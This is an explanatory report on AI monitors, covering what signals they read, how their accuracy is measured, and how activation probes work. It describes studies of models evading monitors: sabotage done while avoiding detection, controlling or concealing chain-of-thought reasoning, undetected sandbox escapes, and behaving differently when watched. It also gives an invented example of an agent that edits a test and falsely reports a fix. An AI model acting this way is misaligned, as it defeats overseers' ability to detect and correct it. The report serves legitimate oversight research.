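# Which signals beyond the transcript AI oversight systems should be allowed to see

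## What an AI monitor can read, and how its accuracy is measured

An AI monitor checks another AI system at work and flags sessions in which that system may be misbehaving or being misused. Most monitors are classifiers or language models. The need for them has grown with AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, reading each result before choosing the next call. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, alongside older kinds of security and network monitoring.

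The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of a system in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and "other available evidence". This other evidence can include the numbers inside the model, the records that tools keep and the condition of the machines the agent has been working on.

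### What each signal records of one session

In an invented session, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test that checks whether a billing program rounds refunds to the nearest cent. The agent reads the test and the billing code, runs the test suite, and then changes the expected amount in the test to the wrong one. It runs the suite again and replies that it has fixed the rounding error.

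The agent's *outputs* are its messages to the programmer and its tool calls, including the edit to the test. An action-only monitor reads these outputs but not the agent's written reasoning. Here, it could detect that the agent changed the test but not the billing code.

The agent may also write out its reasoning before it acts, which researchers call its *chain of thought*. A line such as "the rounding function is used everywhere, so changing the expected value is easier" would be evidence of intent, which the edit alone does not provide. But the agent could make the same edit without writing such a line.

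*Activations* are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). People can't read them as prose, so a monitor uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A probe for deliberate falsehoods might give a high score on the words "fixed the rounding error". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that reads activations before the model makes a tool call, whereas logs and output checks reveal a wrong call only after it has run.

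An *input attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to a given output. For example, a file in the billing project might contain the comment "if this test blocks a release, change the expected value". If that comment scored high for its contribution to the agent's edit, this would suggest that the agent was following text it had found, while a low score would make it more likely that the agent acted on its own initiative.

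A *tool log* is a record of what a tool executed, written by the tool or the infrastructure around it. For this session, it would include the commands that ran, their times and exit codes, and perhaps the files and network connections they opened. *Environment state* is the state of the files, databases, accounts and connections that the agent can change, before and after it acts. Comparing the two versions of the billing project would show that one test had changed and the rounding function had not, regardless of what the agent claimed in its closing message.

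The *transcript* is the text record of all this: the programmer's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, the replies it received from the tools and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought. The transcript includes each tool call as the model wrote it, but not the tool's own record of what it ran, nor activations, input attributions or environment state.

The boundary matters because a transcript and a detailed log can record the same action differently. If the agent calls a script named run_tests.sh, the transcript may hold only the script's name, while the log holds every command inside it. Engineers can record actions at different levels of the system. *A²E* (2026), an auditing framework, records them where the agent's software calls models and tools, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's description of its own run. *AgentSpy* (2026) starts the agent in an isolated environment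 that records each action at a lower level, in the operating system.

Monitors in use today may see only part of the transcript, and some also see information outside it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later version that also uses environment state, which is information from outside the transcript. This classifier receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved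 work, and checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. The same upload command can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code ends up.

### Who might read a signal

Three kinds of overseer could use these signals, and they start from different positions.

The model's developer built it and may also run it, so the developer can in principle collect everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system in layers: activation probes at the bottom, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, human responders. The system is a live monitor, meant to catch a particular session in time for someone to intervene.

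A business that deploys the model usually rents it, so the activations stay on the developer's servers unless the business runs a model with downloadable weights. The billing company in the example owns the repository and the machines, so it can keep tool logs and compare environment states without asking anyone. A business may also have some control over a monitor that the developer supplies. Anthropic lets administrators make auto mode the default for a whole organisation or switch it off, and lets customers add actions that the classifier must never approve.

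An outside auditor instead checks whether the developer's safety claims hold up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as rigorous third-party verification based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would want to know whether the monitor would have caught the billing agent misbehaving, and would seldom need to catch the agent directly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the developer to test safety claims, such as the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

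Whether any of these overseers should have a given signal depends on how much it improves detection, weighed against four concerns. First, computing, storing and reviewing the signal takes resources. Second, it may compromise privacy, since a log or a snapshot of a repository can expose a customer's code and other people's data. Third, a model trained against the signal may learn to appear harmless on it while behaving as before. Fourth, giving outsiders access may be impractical. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and suggest arrangements such as letting a few members of an audit team read material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

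### Measuring how well a monitor works

Estimating how much a signal adds requires a measure of accuracy. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor into a view (what it reads), a cadence (at which points it reads) and a scoring function, which returns a number for how suspicious the material looks. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold set by its operator. Giving a monitor tool logs or activations changes its view, so the measure of accuracy should show how much its alarms improve.

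Two rates measure a monitor's accuracy at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

The two stages of the auto mode classifier show the trade-off between false positives and missed actions. A fast first stage, tuned to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls in Anthropic's internal traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real "overeager" actions, which are dangerous steps beyond what the user had authorised. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The set contained only 52 overeager actions, so this result is compatible with a true miss rate for the full system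 anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

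A monitor with an AUROC above 90% can still produce mostly false alarms, because bad sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is bad.

The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision. If bad sessions make up a fraction *p* of the total, *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

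precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

When *p* is tiny, *F* dominates the sum, as a few variations on the example show.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

Raising a monitor's detection rate to 100% barely changes the reviewers' queue, but cutting false positives tenfold makes the share of real cases in it about nine times as large. A small team may therefore find a monitor that misses half of the bad sessions more usable than one that catches them all, if it produces far fewer false positives.

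A rate of 100 in a million is plausible. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 of them triggered alerts of moderate severity and none triggered the highest level. That is at most 100 alerts per million sessions. This is only a rough guide to the number of bad sessions, because many alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests and the count excludes anything the monitor missed.

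AUROC doesn't show how well a monitor performs at a low false positive rate, because it averages over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all traffic. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 95%. The first ranks 90% of bad sessions above every harmless session and scores the remaining 10% no better than chance. The second ranks 5% of harmless sessions above every bad one and the other 95% below every bad one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first monitor catches about 90% of bad sessions and the second catches none.

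Real monitors show the same gap, though a smaller one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor that combined activations with observable behaviour and reached an AUROC of 95.7% on one dataset. With its threshold set for a false positive rate of at most 5%, the monitor detected only 64% of the bad cases. The study had set 80% in advance as the minimum for a useful monitor.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compares two language models using the same published monitoring prompt, AlignmentCheck, on recorded sessions in which planted instructions had sometimes hijacked an agent. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 93.0% with Llama 3.3 and 93.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the prompt's own rule for raising an alarm, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%, while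 their detection rates were within two percentage points of each other. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude.

Precision depends on the mix of sessions in the test. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for its detector but cautions against relying on the figure, because 87% of the test runs were failures. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session. At a 2% attack rate, one of the simple detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a precision of 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all routine and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A detection rate at a stated, low false positive rate does not depend on how common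 attacks are. It still depends on what the harmless sessions look like, so a trustworthy figure comes from traffic similar to what the monitor will see in use.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. In auto mode, a false alarm blocks one action and the agent usually finds another route, so Anthropic can accept a rate of 0.4% per tool call. If errors were independent, a session with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false block, which would be unworkable if a person had to review every block. People also become less vigilant as they tire. When Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, those who saw it early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. A long queue of false alarms would probably tire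 reviewers in much the same way.

None of these rates measures when the alarm came. Pramod and colleagues therefore give a monitor credit only if its first alarm comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the tool call that completes the harm. In one of their recorded sessions, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The ordinary measures would count an alarm at message 71 as a detection, even though the passwords had been sent three messages earlier.

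## What monitors catch when they read only text

A language-model monitor is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. The prompt starts by describing the conduct to look for, which AISI says typically includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The operator's software then adds the material to be reviewed and asks for a score, for example from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certain misbehaviour).

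Operators can set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on sessions they believe to be harmless. If 1% of those sessions score 70 or more, a threshold of 70 gives a false positive rate of 1%. They can then measure the detection rate at that threshold by running the monitor on sessions they know to be harmful.

In the billing example, the agent's edit would look suspicious to an action-only monitor, but many harmless sessions look much the same because programmers sometimes correct faulty tests. The monitor might score the billing session and the harmless ones at 55. If it could also read the agent's remark that changing the expected value was easier, it might score the billing session at 90.

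AISI built a monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations, and revised it repeatedly to reduce false positives. Its researchers then estimated the monitor's miss rate on a set of cheating attempts that people had identified. They treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may still have missed some cases.

### What written reasoning adds

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares action-only monitors with monitors that read the chain of thought. Its 13 evaluations span 24 environments and use three designs. In an intervention evaluation, the researchers plant an influence, such as a hint that gives away the answer to a science question, and the monitor judges whether it affected the model's response. In a process evaluation, the monitor looks for the steps a task requires, such as the theorems used in a proof. In an outcome-property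 evaluation, the monitor predicts a property of the final answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task despite lacking the necessary information.

The researchers score a monitor by multiplying its detection rate *D* by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone:

score = *D* × (1 − *F*),

where *F* is the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing, and tossing a coin scores 25%.

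In the study's practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons longer. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute. Weak monitors also improved when given more compute per case, and they improved faster if they could read the chain of thought.

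These scores are better for comparing what different monitors gain from the same text than for predicting how useful an alarm would be. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate scores 81%. But if 100 sessions in a million are bad, as in the earlier example, fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms would be real.

Reading more text can also make a monitor worse at detecting sabotage. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, Arike and colleagues (2026) instructed agents in three test environments to carry out sabotage while avoiding detection. Monitors often did better when they could read less of the agent's reasoning and actions.

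One comparison tested a monitor on two versions of the same model. The reasoning version was trained to think at length in writing before answering, while the non-reasoning version could still write out brief thoughts. The monitor read only this written reasoning, and its detection rate was 61.7% on the non-reasoning version and 20.0% on the reasoning version.

There are two likely causes. A long text can bury the few lines that matter, and an agent that writes more has more room to give an innocent explanation, which the monitor may accept. Anthropic's engineers had the same worry about persuasion when they removed the agent's prose from the auto mode classifier's input.

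Arike and colleagues responded by splitting the work between two monitors. One picks out the relevant excerpts from a session, and the other scores only those. With GPT-5 as the monitor on a set of coding tasks, the pair detected 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best monitor, without raising the false positive rate.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different situations. Arike's agents had instructions to avoid detection, so they wrote their reasoning partly with a monitor in mind. Many of OpenAI's evaluations instead planted an influence and checked whether the model's reasoning revealed it. Reading the chain of thought probably helps most when the model has no reason to mislead the monitor.

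### Overlooked evidence and missing evidence

The excerpts came from the same session, so the gain from extracting them shows that the original monitors overlooked evidence they already had. A monitor can also miss a bad session because the text contains no evidence of it.

Both could happen with the billing agent. The test file contains the size of the refund and the amount the program should return, so a monitor that did the arithmetic would find that the new amount was wrong. A monitor that skipped the arithmetic and let the edit pass would have overlooked evidence in the text. But if the agent wrote no reasoning, an honest mistake and a deliberate cheat could produce exactly the same transcript, and no monitor could tell from reading it whether the agent knew the amount was wrong.

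A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, makes the distinction exact. For a text *T*, take the ratio

*P*(*T* given a bad session) / *P*(*T* given a harmless session).

The ideal monitor that reads only a session's text ranks sessions by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a bad session produces that text divided by the probability that a harmless one does. At any given false positive rate, no other text-only monitor can have a higher detection rate. If bad and harmless sessions produce every text equally often, the ratio is always 1, and even the ideal monitor can only guess. Better prompts and stronger monitors can close the gap between a real monitor and the ideal one, but improving on the ideal requires a signal beyond the text.

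Nobody can calculate this ratio for real sessions, but investigators can approximate the test. After an incident, they can give the same text to a stronger model or to a person who knows what happened. If that reader can point to a passage that should have been flagged, the monitor missed it. If not, the text probably lacked the evidence, although an even better reader might find some.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. One failure can affect several indicators, so the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail because the monitor is weak or because it colludes with the model it is watching. If only this condition fails, the evidence was available and a better or more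 independent monitor might have used it.

Miss rates measured on known cases mostly reflect evidence that the monitor overlooked. AISI's set of cheating attempts, for example, contained only those that people had identified. A monitor could catch all of them and still miss any cheating that left no trace in the material those people examined.

### Why the baseline is weakening

Until recently, researchers had fairly good reasons to expect that evidence of serious misbehaviour would appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. In May Jordan Taylor, an AISI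 researcher giving a personal view, said that AIs that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught, but that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode".

By December, Taylor and colleagues were reporting that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

The clearest change is in how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive reasoning steps it can take before producing the next token. Writing down intermediate steps removes much of this limit. Models therefore used to have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, and a monitor could read it.

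AISI tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Other researchers found a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's 50% time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes.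 At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken two to four years. The Astra estimate is rough, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly everything in the test suite.

A three-minute horizon is already long enough for the billing agent's decision to change the test, which takes very little thought. Longer horizons matter more for misconduct that needs planning, such as sabotage spread over several files. Redwood Research suggests that companies track the horizon, because a model can do at least that much thinking without it appearing in the reasoning a monitor reads.

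This ability seems to grow with ordinary progress in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links it to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought.

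Lowering perplexity makes models more capable in general, so developers are unlikely to stop doing it for the sake of monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that every leading developer should publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

Wang and colleagues say that some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover points to reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same layers several times. This would let the model take more reasoning steps before it has to write anything.

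Models are also getting better at controlling the reasoning they write down. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models were explicitly instructed to do this, and that AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in normal use.

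Wang and colleagues found that models can gain more of this control from reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for their behaviour, or from training on text written by other models. The March study had found less control in models that had undergone additional post-training, the stage at which developers usually apply reinforcement learning. So the effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on what it rewards.

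A model's ability to control its reasoning only imperfectly predicts how well a monitor will do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models, using six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. The strength of the relationship depended on the evaluation and on what the models were asked to control. For example, a model might be good at avoiding a particular word but still reveal that a hint had influenced it.

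OpenAI's system card for Astra, its report on the model's testing, concludes that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Although Astra may be harder to catch, OpenAI's evaluations found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate safety and security restrictions.

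Reading only actions does not avoid the problem. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what an agent can reach) while an action-only monitor watched. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, reached 32%.

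These percentages exclude the runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Since an agent escapes by calling tools, the text probably contained some trace of many of the undetected attempts, and a better monitor might have caught some of them.

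Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested. In one alignment evaluation described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. This makes a monitor's measured detection rate less reliable, because misbehaviour in real use may differ from misbehaviour in the test.

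Monitors that read only text still catch a good deal. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, although an agent able to alter those records could undermine that evidence. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

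Developers may also be able to recover some of what they have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* given *C*),

where *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* is the output and *H* measures uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the reasoning removes much of the uncertainty about what the model will do. It needs no monitor, which matters because penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

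The researchers tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to get past a monitor and another trained to write shorter reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. The method makes written reasoning more informative, but a model can still reason without writing. For tasks it can do that way, a developer would still need another way to check whether the written reasoning was complete.

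## How a monitor reads a model's internal activations

A model computes activations whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads them can look for evidence that is missing from the transcript. Most of these monitors use probes, which turn activations into a score. Other tools try to translate activations into words, which are easier to read than a score but harder to check.

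### From a vector to an alarm

An engineer chooses one of the model's layers and copies its vector *h* for each token as the model runs. A linear probe, the simplest kind, then scores each vector:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the matching weight in *w*, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

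Suppose the billing agent's closing message is "I fixed the error" and the activations for that message contain three numbers each (real ones contain thousands). A probe for deliberate falsehoods has *w* = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −1.

| Token | *h* | *w*·*h* |
|---|---|---|
| I | (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| fixed | (1.8, 0.2, 0.6) | 4.0 |
| the | (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| error | (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) | 2.0 |

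For "fixed", the calculation is 2 × 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 4.0. Adding *b* gives 3, and sigmoid(3) is 0.95. For "the", the same steps give 0.31.

The monitor needs one score for the whole message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combines the token scores and then applies the sigmoid. The average of the four scores is 1.5, so *p* = sigmoid(1.5 − 1) = 0.62. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, the message passes.

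Bad examples often make up half of a probe's training data but only a tiny share of real traffic, so reading a score of 0.62 as a 62% chance of a lie exaggerates the risk. Operators can instead choose the threshold from scores on harmless sessions, as they do with text monitors.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

Averaging the token scores works well when the evidence is spread over the whole text, but a long text can dilute a short piece of evidence. Taking the maximum avoids this because the surrounding text doesn't lower the highest score.

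An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, with the weights adding up to 1. A windowed probe averages each short run of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so one odd token has less effect than it would if the probe kept the highest single-token score.

The table shows these rules applied to the agent's message, first alone and then followed by 96 neutral tokens that each score 0. For the message alone, the attention probe gives the four tokens weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. In the longer text, it gives each neutral token the same weight as "I".

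| Rule | Combined score | *p*, message alone | *p*, with 96 neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Attention | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best two-token window | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The maximum has a weakness of its own: every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a probability *q* of scoring above the threshold, a text of *n* tokens raises a false alarm with probability

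1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

### Layers, small networks and follow-up questions

Kramár and colleagues read a single layer, halfway through the model. This keeps the probe simple, but the relevant information may be clearer in another layer. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception probes from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

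A linear probe is also limited because it measures only how far a vector lies in one direction, so it cannot recognise a property that is present when exactly one of two numbers is high. A small neural network can recognise such a property because it combines the numbers in stages before producing a score. This limitation may matter for detecting deception, since Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models represent different forms of deception in different directions.

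The researchers compared four monitor designs on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. Two designs read only the last token and average the results from every layer. One of these trains a linear probe on each layer, and the other trains a small network. The remaining two designs combine information across layers and tokens. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within five percentage points of each other. But on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the designs that combined layers and tokens reached 98%, compared with 89% for the averaged linear probes and 94% for the averaged networks.

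A probe's score can also be high for reasons unrelated to deception, such as the subject of the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this bias by adding a follow-up question to a copy of the session, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They fill in the answer "No" and score it, then replace it with "Yes" and score that. The monitor uses the difference:

contrast = score("No") − score("Yes").

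In the billing session, "No" would be false. It might score 5 and "Yes" 3, giving a contrast of 2. In an honest session on the same code, "No" might score 3 and "Yes" 5, giving a contrast of −2. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything about the session that raises both equally.

The wording of the question matters most for small models. On the smallest model tested, changing the wording moved the AUROC by up to 33 percentage points. For one set of long sessions, the researchers had to ask more specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false positives. An operator who does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect may find it hard to write such a question.

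### Where the training labels come from

To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activations and adjust *w* and *b* to reduce the gap between scores and labels. For an example with label *y* (1 for bad, 0 for harmless), the usual measure of the gap is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the billing message is labeled 1, its score of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.47. If it is labeled 0, the same score gives a loss of 0.97, and training pushes the score down.

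The probe learns whatever separates the two groups, including accidental differences in how the researchers collected them. If the dishonest examples were longer, it could learn to detect length instead of dishonesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples and controlled for length and the number of messages.

Security experts can often tell whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack by reading it. Lies are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. If the billing agent believed the new expected amount was right, its claim to have fixed the error would be an honest mistake.

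Hollinsworth and colleagues look only for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They accept any of three kinds of evidence about what the model believes.

- **The session itself.** If a tool has just reported that a file is unchanged, they assume that the model believes this.
- **The model's answer without pressure.** In one test, they kept only the questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a misleading hint and treated a changed answer as a knowing falsehood.
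- **The model's training.** If a model could do well on its training data only by absorbing a fact or a goal, they assume that it believes it.

Any of these could be wrong in a particular case. For instance, a model might overlook a tool's report, or a hint might persuade the model instead of pressuring it to lie.

The training dataset, FIBS, relies almost entirely on evidence in the session, so the same labels work for any competent model. About three-quarters of its 163,016 transcripts adapt existing datasets by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an answer. The original reply and the added answer can each be honest or dishonest. Because models rarely deceive spontaneously, another 18% include lies that models told in games, under pressure or on instruction.

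An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Probes kept improving with more training data, up to the largest amount available. But most of the examples are artificial, and only 5.5% contain written reasoning, so real agent sessions may look quite different.

One experiment shows how hard it is to verify a label that describes what a model believes. Researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan. At a false positive rate of 2%, a probe caught 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free customers.

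The probe may have missed the second set of lies, or the model may not have believed that it had the goal when talking to free customers, in which case the denials were not lies. The researchers favour the second explanation. They found something similar in a model whose denials the probe could barely classify, with an AUROC of 63%, which rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour the model was denying.

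### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people defending a system ask many of the same questions as people attacking it. The probes read the user's prompts but not Gemini's replies.

The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They then tested the probes on kinds of prompts unlike those in the training data, including very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or among several code repositories.

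The table shows how often each design missed a long attack and how often it flagged a harmless long prompt. The overall error covers all nine test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
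| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The averaging and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as the earlier example suggests. When the attention probe was switched to a maximum, it caught all of them but also flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts.

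Scoring the text in short windows recovered most of the lost performance. The researchers chose a probe that uses attention to average each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After trying roughly 2,500 candidates, it found a design that worked about as well. That design also relies on extreme values instead of an average over the whole text.

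Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high. An ordinary attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's design on academic datasets where the training and test examples were alike. The new designs are therefore mainly useful when a monitor must handle inputs unlike its training data.

The chosen probe also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several messages and 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security that resembled attacks. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

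They also paired a probe with a language-model classifier and set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, and those that score above the upper one trigger an alarm. The language model classifies only the prompts in between.

The best pairing of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent fewer than one in ten prompts to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A combination can beat both parts because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. But the gain in accuracy is uncertain, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data and the margins of error overlap. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

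### Breaking an activation into named features

A probe looks for one property and needs labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and splits each activation into many parts:

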